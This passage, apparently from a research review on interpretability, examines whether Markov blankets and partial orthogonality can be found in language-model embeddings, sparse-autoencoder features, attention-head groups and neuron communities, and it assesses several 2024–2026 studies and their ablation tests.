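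Every partial orthogonality between the vectors corresponds to a real independence, but some independences have no counterpart among the vectors. In the example of the two coins and the bell, each variable is in the Markov boundaries of the other two, so the matrix has no zeros. The vectors for the coins therefore have a nonzero dot product, although the coins are independent.

This method needs as many dimensions as there are variables, but real embeddings have far fewer. For example, the vectors for "vegetable", "eggplant" and "tomato" need three dimensions. In a plane, projecting out "vegetable" would leave the residuals of "eggplant" and "tomato" on the same line, so they couldn't be perpendicular unless at least one of them was zero.

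Jiang and colleagues show that projecting the vectors onto random directions approximately preserves the independences in a smaller space. A random projection of n vectors changes each of their dot products by at most ε if the number of dimensions is proportional to ln n / ε². The required number of dimensions therefore depends little on vocabulary size, and going from 50,000 variables to 100,000 raises it by only about 6%.

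The size of the boundaries matters much more. Calculating a residual given r words requires inverting an r-by-r matrix of their dot products. Each row contains r errors of up to ε, which can add up to rε. To keep that total fixed, ε has to shrink in proportion to 1/r, and this alone makes the required number of dimensions grow as r². A boundary of 50 words would need about 100 times as many dimensions as a boundary of 5. The theorem is therefore most relevant to systems whose variables each have a small boundary.

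These vectors preserve the independences because someone built them from a list of the independences. Whether training produces similar vectors is a separate question.

### Where the geometry could come from

Nobody appears to have directly replicated the CLIP experiments, but later work may explain the eggplant example. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) compares how often words appear near each other in text with their distance in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. The distance between two words is the number of steps between them in the hierarchy. Co-occurrence, corrected for how common each word is, decays roughly exponentially with this distance.

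In word2vec, an older method for learning embeddings, co-occurrence approximately determines the dot products between word vectors. For a small hierarchy of organisms, Nava and Wyart fitted the formula

dot product = 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × distance).

With exponential decay, similarities multiply along a path, as correlations do in the Gaussian chain. A parent and child, such as "animal" and "bird", would have a cosine similarity of exp(−1.235) ≈ 0.29. "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, so their similarity would be 0.29², or about 0.085. Projecting out "animal" makes the similarity between "bird" and "fish" exactly zero.

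If the formula held exactly, every word in the hierarchy would have a small, unique Markov boundary made up of its parent and its children. For example, the boundary of "animal" would be "organism", "bird" and "fish". Jiang and colleagues hoped to find exactly this structure, which requires only a regular pattern in how often words occur together.

Real embeddings satisfy the formula only approximately, because it describes the average for all pairs at a given distance and individual pairs vary around it. The embeddings also have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, so exact boundaries in the full vocabulary would still be only reconstructions. Nava and Wyart tested a different consequence of their theory, that the main directions of variation separate broad branches (such as plants and animals) before finer ones. They found this pattern in word2vec and in the output vectors of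 Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. A useful next test would be whether parents and children form better approximate boundaries in these models than equally similar words do.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), whose first author is also Jiang, connects orthogonality to statistics in another way. It assumes that a graph describes how hidden concepts depend on one another and that a model has learned the right probabilities. If two concepts are separated in the graph, switching one changes the model's output vector in a direction perpendicular to the change in the model's context vector when the text reveals the other. The theorem relates changes in vectors from two different spaces, so it doesn't give Markov boundaries for words.

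### Orthogonality without learning

One has to know how often orthogonality would appear anyway before treating it as a sign of learned structure. This became a point of dispute over *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2025), a later study from the same research group. Park et al. estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3. They proposed that the vector for a narrower concept, such as "bird", is the vector for the broader concept, "animal", plus a perpendicular refinement.

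*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses the term "conditional orthogonality" for perpendicularity between levels of a hierarchy, with no restriction on concepts at the same level. Partial orthogonality, despite the similar name, is a different requirement that would also make the refinements for "bird" and "fish" perpendicular to each other.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis of Park et al. with categories of random, unrelated objects and found much the same orthogonality. Categories also looked orthogonal when the researchers replaced the trained vectors with untrained ones. They attribute these results to the analysis's initial "whitening" transformation, which makes the vectors in a vocabulary as perpendicular to one another as it can, and to the fact that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. In the 2,048 dimensions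 of Gemma 2B, the typical cosine between two random vectors is about 0.02.

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and added some in a revised version. But he disputed one of the critics' examples, in which "joy" and "sadness" seemed unrelated. When he estimated a vector for each, they had a cosine similarity of 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random directions.

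The whitening objection does not apply to the CLIP experiments, which used a different method, but the point about high dimensions still applies. Once the direction that CLIP's text vectors share is removed, most pairs of words should have small residual similarities, whichever words are projected out. Evidence for a boundary therefore has to come from the few pairs that would otherwise have been similar.

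### From measured dependence to word vectors

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap*, use a related idea in reverse. They start with measurements from a system, such as a car's sensors, in which only some variables have names, and try to name the rest. Their method, CausalBridge, first estimates a causal graph from the measurements. It then gives each unnamed variable a vector in a text encoder's embedding space, while the named variables keep the vectors of their names.

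CausalBridge adjusts the unknown vectors until their geometry reflects the data. For each pair of variables with known causes, it subtracts the part of each vector that the causes explain. The cosine similarity of the two residuals should match the statistical dependence that remains between the variables given their causes. If the variables are independent given those causes, the residuals should be perpendicular.

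In one recorded drive, an unnamed channel lay between vertical acceleration and pitch rate (how quickly the car's nose tips up or down) in the estimated graph. CausalBridge correctly named it "longitudinal acceleration", while one competing method called it "pitch rate" and another "front left wheel speed". When half the channel names were hidden, CausalBridge was 2.2 times as accurate as the strongest competitor at naming the car's channels.

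The result suggests that dependences between variables can help locate their names in an embedding space, but it supports Jiang and colleagues only indirectly. CausalBridge imposes the match between residuals and dependence, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary embedding already has this structure. It also fine-tunes the text encoder, learns how causes should combine, and uses a language model to write the final name. Many arrangements of vectors satisfy its constraints, so it adds a preference for vectors close to English phrases. It conditions only on a variable's causes, whereas a Markov boundary also includes the variable's effects and their other causes.

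Zhang and colleagues mention neural network features as a future application but have not tried it. The variables would then be activations, so the dependencies between them would be statistical, measured over many inputs.

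## Dependence graphs of language-model features

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to apply Friston's particular partition to the activations of a trained language model. Such a study would have to sort recorded activations into internal, sensory, active and external states, then check that these states influence one another only in the directions that Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) allows.

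Some papers on language models use the term "free energy" in a different sense. An attention head gives each position in a text a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) proves that these weights minimize a free energy, which combines the average score with the entropy of the weights. This follows from the conversion formula alone, so it also holds for an untrained head, and it involves no division between inside and outside. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) cites Friston in its study of attention heads, but it is unclear whether the paper uses his partition.

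The nearest work estimates which features of a language model depend on one another, without looking for an agent.

### Concepts that an SAE splits up

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts in the language model Llama 3.1 8B lie along curves or surfaces, which they call concept manifolds, rather than single directions. For example, when they varied the day of the week in a sentence, the activations formed a circle, and years formed a helix. The model also uses these shapes. When they moved an activation along the temperature curve, the model's preferred description shifted smoothly through a range of words from "freezing" to "burning".

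An SAE has only straight directions to work with, so it can represent a circle in several ways:

| | Which entries are active for a given day | Couplings within the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Capture** | the same few for every day, with different strengths | positive |
| **Shattering** | one entry, which responds only to that day | negative |
| **Dilution** | several redundant entries, some of them shared with other days | mixed |

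The last column refers to an Ising model, which Bhalla and colleagues use to find the entries that belong together. Under shattering and dilution, no single entry represents the whole concept, so a researcher has to find the group of entries before looking for the concept's boundary.

### Fitting the Ising model

The fit has four steps:

1. Run the SAE on many inputs and reduce each dictionary entry to two values, with s_i = +1 if entry i is active and −1 if it is not.
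2. Assume that the probability of any combination of values is proportional to exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i), where the first sum covers each pair once. The field h_i reflects how often entry i is active, and the coupling J_ij is positive if entries i and j tend to be active together once the others are known.
3. Estimate the fields and couplings, with a penalty that favours few links.
4. Ignore the signs of the couplings and use a standard algorithm, Louvain community detection, to find groups of entries with strong couplings. Then check whether each group's activity varies along only a few dimensions, as it should if the group represents a simple shape.

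The third step can't use the full probability directly. Making the probabilities add up to 1 requires a sum over every combination of values, and 512 entries have more than 10¹⁵⁴ combinations. Bhalla and colleagues therefore maximize the pseudo-likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts each entry from all the others. In an Ising model, this prediction is a logistic regression:

ln [ P(s_i = +1 | others) / P(s_i = −1 | others) ] = 2h_i + 2 Σ_j J_ij s_j.

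*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) uses the same regressions to group attention heads.

The equation also shows why an entry's neighbours form its Markov boundary. Entries with zero coupling to entry i drop out of the sum, so they add no information about entry i once the values of the coupled entries are known. The coupled entries are therefore a blanket, and none of them is redundant, because changing the value of any one changes the odds.

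This is a statement about the fitted model, and it assumes that every combination of values has a positive probability. TopK, a common type of SAE, violates this assumption because it keeps a fixed number of entries active for every input, so the values of all but one entry determine the last. The fixed count also makes the couplings ambiguous. Adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the relative probability of any allowed combination, so a coupling of zero loses its special meaning. In practice, the penalty determines which of the equivalent solutions the fit returns.

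### Why correlation misleads

Suppose one dictionary entry is active in recipes, a second when the text mentions flour and a third when it mentions oven temperatures. Each is active half the time. The recipe entry has a coupling of ln 3 ≈ 1.1 with each of the other two, and those two have no coupling with each other. The recipe entry then has a correlation of 0.8 with each of them, and the flour and oven-temperature entries have a correlation of 0.64 with each other, just as in the Gaussian chain. A graph based on correlations would link flour to oven temperatures, but the Ising model would not, because the two entries are independent once we know whether the recipe entry is active.

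*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) deliberately builds the simpler kind of graph, linking entries that often appear in the same sentence or larger unit of text. Such a graph is useful for exploring a collection of texts, but it doesn't separate direct from indirect relations.

Correlation can also miss pairs of entries that are active together less often than chance would predict, as happens under shattering. In an SAE with 32,768 entries, of which 64 are active at a time, the average entry is active for 1 token in 512. Two such entries that are never active together have a correlation of only −0.002. An Ising coupling can represent this relationship as a large negative number, but estimating it takes a lot of data. Two unrelated entries would be active together about once in 262,144 tokens, or roughly four times in a million. About 2% of unrelated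 pairs would never be active together in a sample of a million tokens. The dictionary contains 537 million pairs, so if all entries were equally active and unrelated, about 12 million pairs would never be active together in that sample.

### A test with known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. They placed 48 shapes at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space, using six versions each of eight types, including circles, spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 dictionary entries on 2 million such points, and varied the number of active entries from 3 to 25.

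The SAEs came closest to capture when about four entries were active. With fewer, entries served several unrelated shapes, and with many more, the representation became diluted. The coupling matrix separated the shapes most cleanly with about 8 to 16 active entries. This makes sense because four shapes that each need two or three dimensions need about ten in total. Bhalla and colleagues present the recovered groups mainly as pictures, which look convincing, but do not report what proportion of entries ended up in the right group.

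The benchmark is easier than a language model in two ways. The 48 shapes need only about 126 dimensions in total, so they could almost fit into the space without overlapping, though their random orientations make them overlap. More importantly, the four shapes are chosen at random each time, so no two shapes tend to appear together. Real concepts often do, as flour and oven temperatures would, so the benchmark doesn't test how well the Ising model separates such concepts, which was the main reason for preferring it to simple correlations.

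### Results in Llama 3.1 8B

For the language model, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on the residual stream at layer 19, using 500 million tokens of text and dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 entries. None achieved compact capture. Reconstructing a concept's shape took many more entries than the shape had dimensions, which is characteristic of dilution. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some entries that respond to the last digit, and so activate every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade.

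Different SAEs also learned different dictionary entries, which matched poorly when Bhalla and colleagues compared them on random text. On inputs from a single concept, however, the SAEs' activity had very similar geometry. This is a good reason to look for boundaries around groups of entries, because a group can stay recognizable even when its members change from one dictionary to the next.

The paper then compared five ways of measuring how closely entries are related. It used three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and the three most relevant entries for each, giving nine pairs within a concept and 27 across concepts. Neither the similarity of the entries' directions nor the ordinary correlation between their strengths separated the concepts. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation gave the clearest separations. Conditional co-activation is the probability that one entry is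 active when another is.

The tie matters because conditional co-activation does not remove indirect relations. The comparison supports grouping entries by activity rather than direction, but it gives no evidence that conditioning on the rest of the dictionary helped. The test was also small and easy, with nine entries from three quite different concepts.

The full procedure, applied to an SAE with 32,768 entries, recovered separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. This is the most interesting result because it suggests that the method can find concepts nobody thought to test for.

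The groups are least reliable under dilution, the regime where Bhalla and colleagues place current SAEs. They score a group by the average sign of its couplings, which is +1 if every pair of entries tends to be active together and −1 if every pair tends not to be. If four entries form two pairs that respond to opposite sides of a circle, the two couplings within the pairs are positive and the four between them are negative, so the average is −1/3. Mixtures of positive and negative couplings are normal under dilution, and the groups no longer stand out clearly. Bhalla and colleagues describe finding the groups afterwards as a workaround.

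### Links between layers

The Ising graph links entries within one layer and has no arrows. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates a graph with arrows from earlier layers to later ones. Its method, CircuitLasso, uses linear regression to predict each component of a later layer from the components of an earlier one, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. On a benchmark of 16 artificial networks and one real task, CircuitLasso recovered the known connections about as accurately as methods that intervene on the network, using a fraction of the computation.

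A component's Markov boundary includes its parents, its children and the children's other parents, but the arrows pointing to it show only its possible parents. For SAE entries, Yin and colleagues fit a separate regression for each pair of layers. A regression from layer 5 to layer 20 leaves out layer 10, so it can show a link even when all the influence passes through layer 10.

They attribute the regressions' prediction errors to approximating a nonlinear network with a linear one, rather than to random noise, because a language model's activations are deterministic. They describe the graph as a map of the strongest dependences and don't claim to recover the exact effect of each connection.

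### From couplings to a boundary

Using the Ising graph to find a boundary raises several further problems. The simplest is that on-off values discard the strengths of the entries. When an SAE captures the circle of weekdays, the same entries are active on Monday and Thursday, and only their strengths differ, so the on-off data contain no information about which day it is.

Discarding activation strengths can also create false links. In the Gaussian chain E – B – I, E and I are independent given B. If a researcher records only whether each variable is above or below its average, the Ising couplings are about 0.58 for the two real links and 0.20 for a false link between E and I. The false link appears because B's binary value doesn't account for all the dependence between E and I, which leaves about 0.01 nats of conditional mutual information between them.

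A pairwise model can also miss dependence among three or more entries. If an entry is active exactly when two others match, as in the earlier example of the two fair coins, all the couplings are zero. Bhalla and colleagues cite evidence that pairwise models account for most of the correlations among biological neurons, but this may not hold for the entries of an SAE.

Even if the couplings were estimated perfectly, the groups would not be Markov blankets. Community detection groups entries that are strongly linked to one another, whereas a group's blanket consists of the outside entries linked to any member. In the recipe example, the algorithm would put all three entries in one group, although the recipe entry is a blanket between the other two. The grouping would thus lose the Ising model's finding that those two have no direct link. One could read each group's blanket from the coupling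 matrix and then measure the leakage on new data, but Bhalla and colleagues had a different aim and don't do this.

The most basic problem is that the SAE has already chosen the variables. As *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) points out, the requirement to reconstruct activations from a few entries doesn't determine how to divide meanings among them. The negative couplings between seven weekday entries exist because the SAE split one concept into seven entries. A dictionary with a single weekday entry would have no such couplings for the same language model.

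Newer methods try to learn such units directly. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduces block-sparse featurizers, which divide the dictionary into small blocks of directions and switch whole blocks on or off. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) writes each activation as

x = Σ z_g D_g + error,

where the sum covers the few active blocks, D_g contains the directions of block g, and z_g is a short list of numbers that gives a position within the block. A whole circle of colours can then occupy one block. The original tests used vision models, where the method revealed that a well-known set of curve-detecting neurons all read from one underlying curved shape.

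Blocks would be more natural variables for a Markov blanket, though someone still has to choose their size. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) also warns that giving a block enough room for a concept doesn't ensure that training will put the whole concept there. Because z_g is a list of numbers, reducing a block to on or off would discard the position the block was designed to keep.

### Dependence between image patches

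A related problem arises when an SAE treats each part of an input separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) studies this in DINOv2, a vision model from Meta that divides each picture into a grid of patches and computes an activation vector for each. A standard SAE adds up its errors and penalties patch by patch, so shuffling the patches doesn't change the total. In probabilistic terms, the SAE assumes that the concepts in one patch are independent of those in the others.

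Real pictures violate this assumption because objects usually cover several adjacent patches. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same picture did. Mencattini and colleagues argue that ignoring this dependence between neighbours fragments features. For example, an entry that responds to grass may be inactive on some patches in the middle of a lawn, which other entries then have to represent.

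Their alternative divides each patch's list of feature strengths into a smooth part, s, which it tends to share with its neighbours, and a local part, r, for edges and small objects. The log probability of a whole picture's strengths is, up to a constant,

−λ_S ‖S‖₁ − λ_R ‖R‖₁ − (μ/2) [ Σ w_ij (‖s_i − s_j‖² − ‖r_i − r_j‖²) + κ ‖R‖² ].

S and R collect the two parts for all patches, and the sum covers pairs of neighbouring patches, weighted by w_ij. The first two terms keep most strengths at zero, as in an ordinary SAE. The middle terms make neighbouring smooth parts similar and neighbouring local parts different. The last term keeps the local parts from growing without limit.

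A concept might have smooth strengths of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 across five patches in a row. An ordinary SAE penalizes this pattern as much as 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, since both have three active patches. But the squared differences between neighbours add up to 1 for the first pattern and 4 for the second, so the new model penalizes the unbroken region less.

This is a Markov field. A patch's strengths appear in the formula only alone or with those of its neighbours, so the neighbouring patches form its Markov blanket within the model. The blanket separates positions in a picture, unlike the Ising couplings, which link dictionary entries.

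Mencattini and colleagues built an SAE around this model, called Spatial-SAE, and compared it with four standard types on artificial data with known concepts. They generated the data by a different process from the one the model assumes, which makes the test fairer. For each type they ran 300 matched comparisons, and Spatial-SAE won the following percentages:

| | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK | BatchTopK |
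| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Match with true concepts** | 85.7 | 98.7 | 100 | 100 |
| **Less mixing of concepts** | 87.7 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 |
| **Active in the right places** | 85.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Reconstruction** | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The reported average win rate of 96% covers the first three rows. Including reconstruction would lower it to 78%. Mencattini and colleagues exclude reconstruction, arguing that a dictionary can reconstruct activations better by mixing several concepts in one entry. That seems reasonable for a study of concept recovery, but a win rate doesn't show the size of each win. Adding the links between patches to the same two-part model improved its score for being active in the right places (F1) by at most 6.9 percentage points.

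The method also helped on real images. With a TopK SAE on DINOv2, it raised two scores. The first measures how well the best entry for each object class detects that class, relative to a detector trained with labels, and it rose from 57.5 to 65.4. The second measures how consistently the entries treat patches from the same region, and it rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Reconstruction got worse, mainly in fine detail.

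These results support the idea that neighbouring patches carry useful information about one another. A Markov blanket would also require distant patches to add no information once the neighbours are known, which is doubtful in DINOv2 because its attention heads connect every patch to every other. The formula also has no terms that link different concepts, so grass in one patch makes grass more likely in neighbouring patches but doesn't affect the probability of a cow. The model therefore drops the assumption that patches are independent but still treats concepts as independent, which is the assumption the Ising fits were meant to relax.

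## Testing statistical groups by intervention

A group of dictionary entries, neurons or attention heads that vary together may have no effect on a network's output. Only an intervention, such as ablation, can show whether it does.

### Why statistics and function can part

Suppose two attention heads become active whenever a text contains a quotation mark, but later layers use only the first head's output. The two heads will be strongly coupled in any statistical model because they respond to the same input, but removing the second won't change the network's output.

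Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two heads are copies and a later neuron needs only one of them, removing either head does no harm, and a researcher who tests heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit in a trained network that distinguishes function words (such as "the") from content words. Removing that unit's output changed the next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats. Removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer's output, and so from every unit that carried the distinction, did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction.

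Removing a group of heads can also improve the predictions, because the heads may all add the same unhelpful signal, which the rest of the network has to compensate for.

### Groups of attention heads

In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Yongzhong Xu looked for groups of heads in three language models with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary "dense" models. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 alternative MLP blocks ("experts") and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Xu used 2,000 examples of natural text and 2,000 artificial texts containing a pattern for the model to continue. The procedure had four steps:

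1. For each head and example, record the largest attention weight that the head gives to any position. Mark the head +1 if this is above its own median and −1 otherwise.
2. Fit an Ising model to these values to get a coupling for every pair of heads.
3. Sort the heads into between 4 and 12 clusters with spectral clustering, an algorithm that keeps strongly coupled heads together, and pick one cluster as the candidate.
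4. Set the outputs of the candidate's heads to zero, and compare the damage with that from removing five random sets of the same size.

Xu calls the last step a closure test. The five tests had the following results, with the loss in nats and the standard deviation across the five random sets after the ± sign:

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change for random sets | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
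| **OLMo, artificial** | 5 in one layer | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | pass |
| **Pythia, artificial** | 25 in seven layers | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | weak pass |
| **OLMo, natural** | 10 in two layers | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | pass |
| **Pythia, natural** | 9 in four layers | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | pass |
| **OLMoE, natural** | 22 in eight layers | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | fail |

In the first test, removing all 16 heads in the layer raised the loss by 1.78, and removing only the five heads raised it slightly more. The five therefore seem to account for everything the layer's heads contribute. However, OLMo could hardly do the artificial task even with all its heads. It chose the right token in 20 of the 2,000 examples before the removal and in 5 afterwards. Its initial loss was 9.47 nats, compared with 10.8 for guessing evenly among its roughly 50,000 tokens. The test shows that these heads affect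 the output, but it provides little evidence about how the model continues patterns.

OLMo's result on natural text is much clearer, because accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%. The damage was 36 standard deviations above the controls, but Xu warns that this figure is so high largely because the five controls happened to agree closely.

For Pythia on natural text, accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, while the loss rose by only 0.05. The correct token's logit, the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, fell by 3.00. Xu concludes that the group matters and that later layers partly make up for its absence, and recommends the logit as the main measure of damage. But lowering every token's logit equally leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The loss is the log of a normalizing total over all tokens, minus the correct token's logit, so the log term must have fallen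 by 2.95, which means the competing tokens' logits fell by about as much as the correct token's. The fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence that the group matters than the fall in the logit.

The test on OLMoE was the only clear failure. When Xu fitted one Ising model to all the natural texts, the clusters had essentially no relation to the heads' known types. Xu suspected that different experts were changing how the heads behaved, so he divided the examples into four sets by their routing and fitted each separately. In one set of 637 examples, the agreement between clusters and known types was 3.05 standard deviations above the average for random divisions, and none of ten random divisions matched it. The best group from that set was statistically real, but removing it improved the model's predictions, reducing the loss by 0.65 nats on those examples and by 1.25 nats on the others.

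This failure may not be due to the mixture of experts, because the group was a weaker candidate than OLMo's groups from the start. It was large, with 22 heads spread over eight layers, and only 2 of those heads had a known type.

### How much the closure tests support

Five controls are too few, because a group no different from a random set would still do more damage than all five one time in six. All four groups in the dense models did more damage than all their controls. If the tests were independent, that would happen by chance only about once in 1,300 times, so together they are stronger evidence than any single test. In the natural-text tests, though, the controls came from anywhere in the network, while the dense models' groups were all in the first few layers. Removing heads from early layers may do more damage whether or not they form a group. A fairer comparison would draw the controls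 from the same layers, as Xu did for the artificial texts.

The search was also not fully unsupervised. Xu had already labelled many heads by what they attend to, such as the previous token, and used these labels to choose the number of clusters and, in part, which cluster to test. Xu also used the same examples to find the groups and to test them. The groups depended heavily on the text, and natural and artificial examples gave quite different clusters in the same model.

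None of the groups is a Markov blanket. The penalty in the Ising fit shrinks the couplings but sets none of them to zero, so in the fitted model each of OLMo's 256 heads has the other 255 in its Markov boundary. The results also don't show that conditioning on the other heads helped. In the two dense models, plain mutual information between pairs of heads matched the known types about twice as well as the Ising couplings did.

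Xu also followed the heads through training and found that a head's visible attention pattern may not reflect its function. After OLMo had trained on 2 billion tokens, the heads that would later attend to the first token barely did so, but removing them already cut accuracy far more than removing random heads did. After Pythia had trained on 1 billion tokens, the heads that attend to the previous token had a sharp pattern, yet removing them improved the loss.

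### Neuron communities in Llama 3.1 8B

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, grouped neurons by their estimated influence on the output instead of their activity. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts and gave each MLP neuron the score

| activation × gradient |,

where the gradient is the rate at which the log probability of the model's top prediction changes with the neuron's activation. For each prompt they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and divided the resulting graph into communities.

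They tested the communities on another 10 million prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. A community explains some layers' contribution to a prediction if it passes three tests:

- Removing the community's neurons from those layers changes the prediction a lot (a divergence of at least 0.7), so the community is necessary.
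- Removing nearly all MLP neurons in those layers also changes the prediction a lot, so the layers matter.
- Removing all the MLP neurons except the community changes it little (at most 0.2), so the community is sufficient.

In the last two tests, the researchers left in place a few "always on" neurons, which score highly on more than 20% of prompts. They included the second test because any group would count as sufficient in layers that have no effect.

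Communities of at most 128 neurons passed within at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, within at least four layers on 8.7%, and within at least twelve on 3.3%. A prompt counts if any of thousands of communities passes for any of many sets of layers, so some passes are bound to be accidental. In a smaller comparison, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. The shuffled communities passed on 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones.

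The same comparison helps show whether activity alone can find functional groups. When the researchers chose each layer's top neurons by activity and ignored the gradients, coverage fell to between 2.5% and 2.7%, slightly worse than shuffling. The shuffled groups are a demanding baseline, because they consist of neurons from communities that had already passed, and an Ising model might do better than a simple ranking by activity. Even so, choosing the neurons that are most active together is evidently a poor way to find functional groups.

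One community of six neurons in six layers makes Llama follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues tested this community on 8,000 prompts that end in "an". Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four "always on" neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053.

These six neurons are also highly redundant. On 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers removed, the researchers tried every combination of the six:

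| Neurons removed from the community | Mean divergence |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0.06 |
| any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| the strongest and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| those two and a particular third | 2.20 |
| all six | 4.56 |

A search that removed one neuron at a time would have missed the whole community. But redundancy varies between communities. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

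Shilov and colleagues changed activity only at the last position of each prompt, so they would miss communities that work across positions. They also caution that a behaviour may depend on a few neurons even if their method finds no community for it.

Researchers can also start from tasks that people have defined. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on 46 tasks in six models. For each task, the experimenters selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest estimated influence. Removing the neurons for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4%, but tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Such groups affect the model's behavior selectively, but they were chosen for their influence on particular tasks, so the results are not evidence that statistical dependence would have identified the same groups.

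### The inputs that determine one neuron

Because of the residual stream, each neuron in a transformer has an enormous set of possible parents. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked how many of these it actually needs. (FFN, for feedforward network, is another name for an MLP block.)

A neuron's input is a weighted sum of what all the earlier components have written to the stream. Knittel and Pfister therefore rank each component by how much its own term varies:

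relevance = (w · u)² × variance of c,

where w is the neuron's input weights, u is the direction the component writes in, and c is its activation after normalization. A component with w · u = 0.5 and a variance of 0.04 scores 0.01. One that is less well aligned, with w · u = 0.1, but has a variance of 4 scores 0.04.

They then kept the actual values of the top-ranked components, replaced all the others with their averages, and recomputed the neuron's input. In four versions of GPT-2 and a small Qwen model, keeping 5% of the components was enough in most layers to tell when the neuron would be active. When they compared a text position where the neuron was active with one where it was not, the recomputed input was higher at the active position more than 90% of the time. When they kept a random 25% of the components instead, it was higher about 70% to 86% of the time.

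These sets can contain many components even though they are small percentages. A neuron in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 has about 43,000 upstream components, so 5% is more than 2,000. Knittel and Pfister regard their figures as upper bounds, and only a fraction of the selected components are active for any one input.

In that experiment, they changed only one neuron's input. When they applied the same kind of selection to every neuron in every layer, so that errors could accumulate, the models' predictions were still nearly as good at moderate levels of selection. In the smaller GPT-2 models, the method lost its advantage over keeping the most variable components as the share kept fell from 10% to 5%. In Qwen, this happened between 25% and 15%.

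This is the closest anyone has come to measuring a neuron's boundary by intervention, but it covers only the neuron's parents. It shows that the selected components are sufficient, but not whether they are necessary, since other selections might work equally well.

### States that separate past from future

A Markov blanket can also separate one time from another. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves among unseen states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The next state depends only on the present one, so the present state is a blanket between the past and the future. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) used such processes to test whether a transformer's activations contain states of this kind.

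The processes had four hidden states and six symbols. In the "easy" version, most states usually emitted a symbol of their own. In the "hard" version, every state emitted the symbols with almost the same probabilities. Abdullah X trained five small transformers on each of three versions, and all 15 predicted the next symbol nearly as well as possible. He then divided each model's activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the true states, and counted how often one cluster followed another in new sequences.

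The first three rows of the table give the divergence between the true and recovered transition probabilities, so lower is better. The last row comes from an intervention in which Abdullah X replaced an activation with one from another sequence, and measured how much more the output changed when the replacement came from a different cluster than when it came from the same cluster.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
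| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Trained model** | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| **Untrained model** | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| **Shuffled clusters** | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| **Extra effect of a different cluster** | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |

The trained model does well on the easy version, but the untrained model does almost as well. When each symbol nearly identifies the state, even random weights preserve enough information to recover the transitions. Training shows a clear benefit only on the medium version.

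In the hard version, the process that produced the data has four discrete states, but a model can't identify the current one. The best it can do is track the probability of each state. Those probabilities vary smoothly, so there is no reason for them to form four clusters, and the model's activations don't divide into four useful states.

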